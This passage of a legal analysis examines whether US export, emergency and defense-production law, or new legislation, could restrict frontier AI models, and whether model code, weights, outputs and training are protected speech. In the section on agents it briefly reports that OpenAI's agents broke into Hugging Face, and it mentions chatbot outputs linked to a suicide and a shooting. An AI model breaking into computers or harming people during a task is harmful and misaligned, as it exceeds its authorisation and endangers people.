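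Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering an ordinary user's prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release, since it reveals nothing. The bureau's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

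Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had this power, but this is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

In reply, the government would probably start with distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's skill this way, then giving foreigners access may amount to gradually handing over the technology. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

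The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay concludes that access to a model likewise should not count as a release just because extraction is possible with great effort. The analogy applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software. For users overseas, the cloud opinions carry more weight. The distillation argument is much stronger against a laboratory that sends millions of prompts than against a lawyer who sends ten.

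A better argument for the government is that some of Fable's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some software for attacking computers is a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable wrote a working attack for someone abroad, that answer might qualify. The user would plainly have received the information, so officials would not have to stretch the word "release".

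However, this argument covers only some answers. A summary of a lease, for example, does not help anyone build a weapon. To justify a ban on all access, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a factual point on which the two sides disagreed. Lutnick's letter also did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use.

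The department could have avoided much of this uncertainty by adding models to its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration began doing so in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips to many countries and created a classification for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it. Even that rule covered weights but not remote access. Legion argued in its complaint that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

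The export regulations exempt software that its owner has made freely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this exemption as a possible defense for Anthropic, but it fits open-weight models better, since Anthropic never published Fable's weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far not been restricted because no one can contain them after publication. Export control is therefore strongest against models that the developer could already switch off.

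### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 may seem more promising. Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block or regulate many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department has used the act to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so remote access is less of an obstacle under this act than under export-control law.

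The obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exception that stops the president from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and photographs. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Legion argued that the exception covered Fable too. The Treasury's own rules limit it to materials that already exist when the transaction takes place. A model writes its answer only after the user asks, so under those rules most new answers would fall outside the exception. But judges would not have to accept the Treasury's reading, and the amendment's text contains no such limit.

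In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act's power to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling has less effect on AI restrictions because the act expressly mentions prohibiting exports but does not mention tariffs. A president who relied on the act to block foreign access to a model would have firmer support in its text, but would still face the Berman Amendment.

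Some officials might instead turn to a 2019 executive order on communications technology, which President Trump issued under the same act. That order was designed to keep dangerous foreign technology out of the United States, whereas the government wanted to stop foreigners from getting a product made by Anthropic, an American company.

The Defense Production Act is mainly meant to make companies supply things rather than restrict them. It lets the president put military orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions on military use. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

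A government lawyer could argue that the president's power to allocate facilities under the Defense Production Act includes a power to steer chips away from a dangerous training run. But the act lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce and critical to defense, and defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. These conditions concern shortages, so the danger posed by a frontier model would not by itself satisfy them.

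### Why broad licensing probably needs Congress

An agency that tried to license AI models in general would face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have spoken clearly before they let an agency claim a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. The Court counted it against the agency that Congress had considered similar programs and declined to pass them. Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation of AI requires new legislation because of this doctrine and other principles of administrative law.

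The Commerce Department would face much the same objections. Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act to govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and nothing in it clearly creates a permit system for products that Americans sell to other Americans. Congress is still debating bills that would create one. Officials' legal position gets weaker the more widely they use this power, because a letter that affects one company for less than three weeks is easier to defend than a permanent system for every frontier developer.

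The government would argue that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security. *Learning Resources* produced no majority view on whether the doctrine limits export controls. Three of the six justices in the majority applied it to the tariffs and rejected an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The three dissenters thought the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs.

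Courts also defer less to agencies than they once did. For forty years they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's long-standing interpretation, but that would hurt the Commerce Department here, because it long held that remote access to software is not an export. Courts do sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but they are reluctant to do so when that reading changes suddenly.

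Even so, a lawsuit against an export-control order is hard to win. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act. *Loper Bright* is based on that law, so the government could argue that the ruling does not fully apply to export controls. The exemption also rules out the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. A challenger therefore has to show that officials acted entirely outside their statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

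Congress has much broader power than the executive to restrict models. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce among the states and with other countries, and frontier developers buy chips and sell access across the country. That power probably also covers a model that a company trains only for its own use. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban marijuana that patients grew at home under state law, because home growing could affect the national market. The Court has set some limits. In 1995 it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity, but training a model for hundreds of millions of dollars clearly is one.

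Congress could also leave the details to an agency, as long as it supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Courts have rarely found that a law fails this requirement. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", and in 2025 it reaffirmed its lenient approach in a case about telephone subsidies. A law requiring an agency to refuse licenses for models that pose an unacceptable risk of mass casualties would very likely meet the requirement, though it would still have to survive a free-speech challenge.

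### Speed and secrecy

A new law would not by itself let an agency act quickly. To issue a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, collects comments, responds to the important ones and publishes a final version. This often takes more than a year, whereas Lutnick sent his letter three days after Fable became public. Mark and Scher expect these procedures to be the largest obstacle to approval regulation.

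"Is informed" letters are fast because they skip almost all of this. Kessler told the House hearing that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. The bureau could also issue a fast rule publicly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in its holding category for newly sensitive items. Every developer would then know the threshold and be subject to the same one.

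Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. But he also warned, according to S&P Global, that the bureau can restrict a model's distribution if its developer bypasses the review process in the June executive order. That warning makes it hard to call the process voluntary.

Congress could let an agency act quickly without giving it unlimited discretion. For example, a law might allow officials to halt a model's release for 30 days on stated grounds, but require published findings and a court's approval for any extension. The agency could act within hours, and the developer would know when the order would end.

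### Favoritism and the "supply chain risk" label

A government that can stop one company's product can use that power to punish the company. This concern was especially strong with the June order because Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court.

That dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. It did so under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the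 designations in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026) that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing them. She also ruled that they had exceeded their authority under the statute and denied the company a chance to respond. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. Its main warning was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government did not dispute evidence that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

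Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute, with one judge dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defense secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

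These cases concern the government as a customer, with wide freedom to choose its suppliers, so the rulings don't establish whether officials may stop a company from selling a model to the public. They do show how easily a policy disagreement can lead to a national security finding, and how differently two courts can treat such a finding.

It is unclear whether the same hostility lay behind the June order. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein relays reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. But Amazon, one of Anthropic's own investors, raised the alarm, and two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 too. If the government had published its reasons and applied a common test, outsiders could judge whether it had treated Anthropic fairly.

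In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block the release of unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Judge Lin's ruling suggests the minimum such a process might require. Before labeling a company a security risk, officials must notify it, disclose their unclassified evidence and let it reply, unless the matter is urgent. In August, the Washington appeals court applied the same principle to Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. An agency facing a newly released model could claim urgency more convincingly than the Pentagon did, but it would need evidence that waiting even a few days for the company's answer was dangerous.

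## Are AI models and their outputs protected speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and lawyers disagree about which parts of an AI system count as speech. There is a good argument for protecting the code that programmers write to train a model, and a much weaker one for protecting the model's weights. A chatbot's answers probably get some protection, mostly because people have a right to read them, although the best-known ruling on chatbots left the question open. Training a model falls somewhere between making speech and running a machine.

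Courts ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity before they ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. In *Ward*, the concerts were speech, but New York City could still control their volume. A ruling that model weights are speech would therefore not by itself invalidate a licensing requirement or a cap, but the government would have to defend the rule under a stricter test than the one for ordinary business regulation.

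| Object | Best reason to call it speech | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Researchers share ideas in it | It also operates a machine |
| Weights | They reflect the texts that developers chose | No one writes or reads them |
| Outputs | People read them and learn from them | There may be no speaker |
| Act of training | It is a step toward producing text | The computation communicates nothing by itself |

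### The code cases

Around 2000, federal appeals courts considered whether code is protected speech, in disputes over limits on exporting encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He needed a license to publish it, and the State Department refused to license either the source code (the version of a program that people write and read) or a paper describing the method.

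In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas exactly and to check each other's work, much as mathematicians use equations. It left open whether this applied to machine-readable object code. The dissenting judge considered source code a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes showed it to one another. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government let Bernstein publish before the judges could rule again.

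*Bernstein* binds no court, but people still cite it for the slogan "code is speech". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads it much more narrowly, to mean only that being code does not stop something from being speech.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where a professor challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can exchange ideas in it, as musicians do in a score. But it said judges should also consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is valid. It sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the export rules could stand.

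In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, which Eric Corley had posted. The court accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer communicates with another, but it upheld the ban because it targeted what the program did to a DVD rather than anything the program expressed. The court added that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense.

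That last point came from *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which involved software that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. The seller marketed it to customers who would follow the signals without using their own judgment. The Second Circuit held that the signals were not protected speech, even though they consisted of words and a person had to act on them. It also held that the seller had to register with the government.

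Orin Kerr, a law professor, thought the reasoning in *Junger* would protect too much, because anything can teach people about itself. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, and robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob one, but that doesn't make the padlock or the robbery speech.

The Third Circuit adopted this criticism on February 12, 2026, in a case involving Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes computer files for 3D-printing firearms. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that has no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether particular code is speech, judges must look at what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for,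 and what it communicates. The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a musical score has no purely functional use and code often does.

Defense Distributed lost because it listed file formats in its complaint without explaining what the files expressed, and then declined a chance to add the details. The court did not rule that gun files can never be speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances because it confirms that the First Amendment can cover code.

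Defense Distributed's lawyer argued in *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (Flores, 2026), which reproduces the appeals court's opinion, that the ruling conflicts with decisions of other appeals courts. The company then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response and the state filed one on November 25, according to the docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). A decision could reshape the law on code, but the justices could also decide only whether Texas or New Jersey should have heard the case, which is the first dispute raised in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026).

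Training code has a strong claim to protection as speech under all of these rulings. People write it in ordinary programming languages, and researchers publish it to explain their methods. A scientist who posts it alongside a paper is in much the same position as Bernstein. But a company that runs the same code on its own chips is giving commands to a computer, which *Corley* leaves outside the First Amendment.

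### Model weights

In early 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models. A group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the code cases. Rozenshtein wrote his article in reply. He compared the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret by looking at them. People share weights so that machines can run the model, not so that other people can read them.

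Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. The government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable, and a limit on weights might similarly violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. But he notes that most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest regulation, though the government could still win if it had an important reason for the restriction that was unrelated to the message.

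The question came up in a dispute over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme hazards, such as help with a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Developers who could not certify this would have had to take precautions against dangerous uses. Those precautions are impossible for a file that anyone can download and alter, so the bill would have kept some models from open release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

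Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, but they defended its legality together in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They relied on a Supreme Court test under which conduct is expressive if someone means to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. They argued that no human writes a model's weights, since an algorithm computes them, and that no human can read them. Leading experts had needed months just to begin to understand a medium-sized model. The three concluded that the bill regulated weights because of the dangerous things they make possible.

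That test is open to attack. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston, the Supreme Court said that speech can be protected even if no one could sum up its message, because otherwise the Constitution would not protect Jackson Pollock's paintings. But Pollock made his paintings for people to look at, and hardly anyone publishes model weights for that reason.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion by separating algorithms from data. Algorithms tell a computer how to do something, and courts let governments regulate many kinds of instructions. Paradis classes weights as data. A language model's weights encode a vast body of human writing that people selected, and courts have long protected an editor's choice of what to include. A model trained only on Fox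 News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis argues that it shouldn't matter that the weights are unreadable, since no one can read the surface of a CD or the raw data of a digital photograph either. Paradis limits the claim to language models. A protein-folding model would receive only whatever protection scientific data gets.

The comparison between model weights and a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD player reproduces a recorded song, while a language model mostly produces new text that depends on the request. Paradis acknowledges that weights are far more abstract than a compressed recording but finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes the difference matter. Since then, the Third Circuit has told judges to consider what, if anything, code communicates and to whom, so the difference now matters legally, at least in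 that circuit.

The argument from editorial choice is better, because people choose the training data and their choices can express a point of view. A law requiring developers to train only on patriotic books would plainly interfere with that choice. But a law limiting the amount of computation used in training still lets developers select the texts, so it is much harder to describe as censorship.

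### Is anyone speaking when a chatbot answers?

No one in this debate argues that a chatbot has free-speech rights of its own. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that its outputs are not speech by its developers or users either. Developers design a chatbot to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither they nor the user have thought of or would agree with. The Lawfare article cites ChatGPT's accurate account of how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. It is hard to see that answer as a message from the engineers, or from the user who asked because they did not know. On this view, a chatbot is a tool that people can use to express themselves, and the Constitution protects such tools less strongly than speech itself.

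Lawyers have looked for precedents on whether free-speech protection extends beyond humans. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts a dispute over Blackie, a talking cat whose owners challenged a business license requirement in Augusta, Georgia. The appeals court doubted that a cat had free-speech rights. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a court brief that the First Amendment should protect only what humans create, as copyright law does. But copyright is meant to reward authors, whereas free-speech law also protects readers, who can learn from a text that has no author.

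In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson wrote that AI programs have no rights and suggested that the companies behind them might have some. They gave more weight to users, who have a right to receive information and a right to use tools to produce their own speech. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the arguments against a new tax and then has it help draft a letter to a newspaper is using both rights.

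Substantial case law protects the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law let the Post Office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened his right to read. The Court did not need to find that the publisher in Beijing had any rights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, lists a series of such rulings and concludes that what matters is what the reader can make of a text, not its source.

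Barthold concedes that humans wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, so the case does not prove that readers have the same right to text that no one wrote. He also sets aside *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which is awkward for his argument. American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist in person, and the Supreme Court recognized their interest in listening but let the government refuse him a visa. A government defending a limit on AI could argue that it, too, is only keeping out a source. Barthold's answer relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to make a bookseller criminally liable for an obscene book he might never have read, because a bookseller who had to inspect every book would stock fewer and the public would have less to read. That reasoning applies better to a rule that makes AI companies block vaguely defined answers than to a rule on whether a model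 may exist.

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. According to a post by the law professor Jane Bambauer in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Volokh asked whether Florida could really forbid ChatGPT to produce criticism of the state's governor. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts would rightly strike down such a law. They disagree with Volokh's side mainly about how much protection outputs get when the government is worried about what people can do with them, such as make a pathogen, rather than the opinions they contain.

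### Editorial choice and the chatbot cases

AI companies also claim protection for themselves, and their best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted the power of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform engages in expressive activity when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, even if it uses algorithms. The majority expressly left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users seem to want.

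Barthold applies *Moody* to the way companies shape a model through training data, later feedback and rules about what to refuse. When Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, people blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed the system. The episode shows that a company can express a view through deliberate settings, but it is less relevant to the rootworm answer, which no one at the company chose. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, took a middle position at a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that some of what developers do is expressive, much of it is not, and the hard part is telling which is which.

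Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised the same doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

That question became important in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company that ran it, which argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. Relying partly on Barrett, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

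Conway did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that this is a strange combination, because the company could defend its users' access to speech even though the court had not accepted that there was any speech to receive. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suspects that defense lawyers took "at this stage" as an invitation to try again once there was more evidence.

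The company asked for an immediate appeal instead, according to University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed the request and warned that, without protection for outputs, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. EFF, a digital-rights group, told the court that a chatbot's words can reflect choices by both its creators and its users. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *Garcia* is weak authority for either side because the trial judge declined to decide the question early in the case. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts it with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.

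Courts had given no definitive guidance on this question by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026). The next answer may come from a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even a clear ruling might not settle much about licensing, because a judge could hold that chatbot answers are generally protected speech but that help with a murder is an exception, as it would be if a person had given it.

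In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a social media platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the ruling as badly wrong. If other judges extended the ruling to chatbots, a company's decision to make its model refuse a request could count as the company's speech, while an answer tailored to the user might not. The user's right to read the answer would be a separate question.

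The AI company xAI has challenged on First Amendment grounds a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Techdirt has no sympathy for such tools but thinks the law is far too broad. Because the law bans a kind of software, this suit is closer to a dispute over limits on AI capability than the suicide and murder cases are, where private people seek damages after the fact.

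### Training as an act

A training run is arithmetic on chips, and no one would learn anything by watching it. A company that trains a model and never shows it to anyone hasn't communicated anything. If training counts as speech, it must be because of what people do before and after the run.

The free-speech argument is that governments can silence people by controlling the steps that come before speech. At the Caucus Academy panel, Barthold, by then at the technology trade group NetChoice, compared limits on AI with a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper. The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax of this kind in 1983. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws about the size and development of language models. Supporters can also quote *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech".

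These authorities have limits. In the Minnesota case, the Court objected to a special tax on the press but accepted that newspapers must obey general economic rules. The Third Circuit treated the line from *Sorrell* as a passing remark, because the Court decided that case on the ground that Vermont was trying to suppress a marketing message. A training limit aimed at biological weapons has a different purpose from Vermont's. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

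The comparison with fire works well only if the government is regulating because of the hazard and not the message. It also works better for a short ban than for a permanent one. A law that permanently closed off an entire medium would give courts more reason to consider what people lost, and language models have become a common way to find information and write.

Litigation over training has so far raised a narrower question, whether a state can make a developer describe its training. A California law requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data, and xAI argues that this violates several constitutional rights, including free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because the company had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). IAPP's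 *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company appealed. The case could end without any ruling on whether training itself is speech.

### Agents that act

Some of these disagreements are purely legal, so more research on AI will not resolve them. Judges must decide whether the right to receive information requires a human author, and whether an editor must choose each output or only the standards behind it.

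Other premises are factual and may stop being true. If researchers learn to read weights well enough to exchange ideas through them, weights will look more like source code. Even then, most people would download them to run the model, which would still matter under the Third Circuit's approach. If developers gain finer control over what a model produces, the model's answers will look more like the developers' own speech. Such control would also make it easier to block dangerous answers without restricting the whole model.

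The growing use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, weakens the speech claim in a different way. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by sending text commands to other computers, and no person needed to read them for the attack to work. Under *Corley*, those commands are not speech, and *Vartuli* suggests that the result would be the same if a person carried out each step without thinking. At the panel, Barthold called the chatbot question fairly straightforward and agreed that agents are harder. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked what the First Amendment could have to do with an agent that buys the wrong airline ticket.

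A Ninth Circuit ruling in August 2026 supports the same conclusion, although it interpreted the federal hacking law and not the First Amendment. The court held that when an AI agent accesses a computer, the law treats a person as the one accessing it. Techdirt notes that determining which person is difficult. If courts trace an agent's actions to someone's conduct, the government can regulate them as conduct.

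The same weights can power both a chatbot and an agent. A rule on what agents may do, such as a ban on making bank transfers without approval, would hardly affect speech. But banning the model itself, or public access to it, would also take it away from people who use it only to read and write. Lawmakers who want to avoid a free-speech dispute therefore have a reason to regulate actions instead, but they may want to regulate because they fear that no one can control what a very capable model does once it exists.

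### The search for test cases

In June 2026, while Fable was still off the market, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball called for lawsuits to settle these questions. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he asked which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are forms of protected expression, and who outside the AI companies could sue. He wanted lawyers to go beyond the slogan that code is speech. Ball also expected that a victory would still allow regulation, especially of AI companies rather than individual models.

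Existing law suggests that the strongest plaintiff would be someone like a historian or novelist who had lost a model they used for research and drafting. They could rely on both the right to read and the right to write, and no one could dismiss their writing as machine instructions. A developer claiming that its weights are speech would have to explain who reads them. Preston Byrne, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, goes further, arguing that a user is both speaker and listener because the model's answers would not exist without the user's prompts. Byrne concludes that Congress probably cannot control how ordinary people use language models.

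Mowshowitz doubts that courts would accept the argument that AI models and their outputs are protected speech. He warns its supporters that if courts did accept it, a government that could not restrict the use of a dangerous model would try to keep people from obtaining or running it, or would stop developers from training it.

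## Would a license, a cap or a secrecy rule survive a free-speech challenge?

Even if courts treat AI development as speech, a license based on safety tests would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, as long as its standards were clear and applicants could get before a judge quickly. A cap on training compute would have a fair chance, depending on why lawmakers adopted it and whether it allowed exceptions. A rule that made scientists get clearance before publishing AI research would usually fail, because it would stop people from sharing what they know.

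Suppose Congress passed three laws:

- The compute cap forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.
- The release license forbids developers to offer a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the public, by download or through an API, until it passes a federal agency's tests for dangerous abilities.
- The secrecy rule forbids scientists to publish more efficient methods of training AI models without clearance from the government.

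If judges assume for the sake of argument that all three laws restrict speech, they must then decide how strictly to review each law and whether the government's reasons justify it.

### The compute cap

The closest precedent for treating a compute cap as a limit on speech is *Minneapolis Star* (1983), a challenge to Minnesota's tax on ink and paper. The state exempted each publisher's first $100,000 of ink and paper a year, so only eleven publishers owed anything in 1974, and the owner of the Minneapolis *Star* and *Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because a government could use a special tax on the press as a threat, and because Minnesota could have raised the money with a general tax. The Court did not find that legislators had meant to punish the company.

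Courts are much more lenient toward general rules of conduct. David O'Brien burned his draft card at a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and in 1968 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under the *O'Brien* test, a rule on conduct may limit speech as a side effect if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court did not apply even that test when New York officials sought to close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. It held that the closure raised no First Amendment issue.

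Under *Arcara*, a rule on conduct may still need free-speech review if it falls disproportionately on people engaged in speech. Developers would rely on that exception, but its scope is uncertain. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) reviewed a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court acknowledged that it had never set out a clear framework for such cases and assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

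The compute cap would mostly affect a few companies that build general-purpose models, whose main products generate text, even though it is worded as a general rule that also covers weather and protein models. Those companies would compare themselves to Minnesota's eleven publishers. The government could reply that Minnesota had no good reason to treat newspapers differently from other businesses, whereas very large training runs carry special risks. The TikTok law named a single company, and the Court accepted this because the app's size and Chinese control made it a special case.

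In a 2023 Scientific American article, *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, John Villasenor imagines a government ban on training or using models above a certain size. Supporters would call it a limit on computation that affects artists only incidentally. Opponents would answer that people use generative AI largely to make prose, images, music and video, so the ban would directly constrain expression. Villasenor contrasts Refik Anadol's AI-generated artwork at New York's Museum of Modern Art with the purely functional software that steers a driverless car. That distinction is hard to apply to a training run, because the resulting model may both write poems and operate machinery.

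#### Is the cap content-neutral?

The cap's wording is neutral because it limits the number of operations, regardless of topic or point of view, but its justification has to be neutral too. If Congress adopted the cap because larger models could explain to a novice how to make a pathogen, opponents could call it content-based, since that danger depends on what a model's text tells a reader. If Congress instead feared that larger models would break into computers or escape human control, its reason would concern the models' actions rather than the content of their text.

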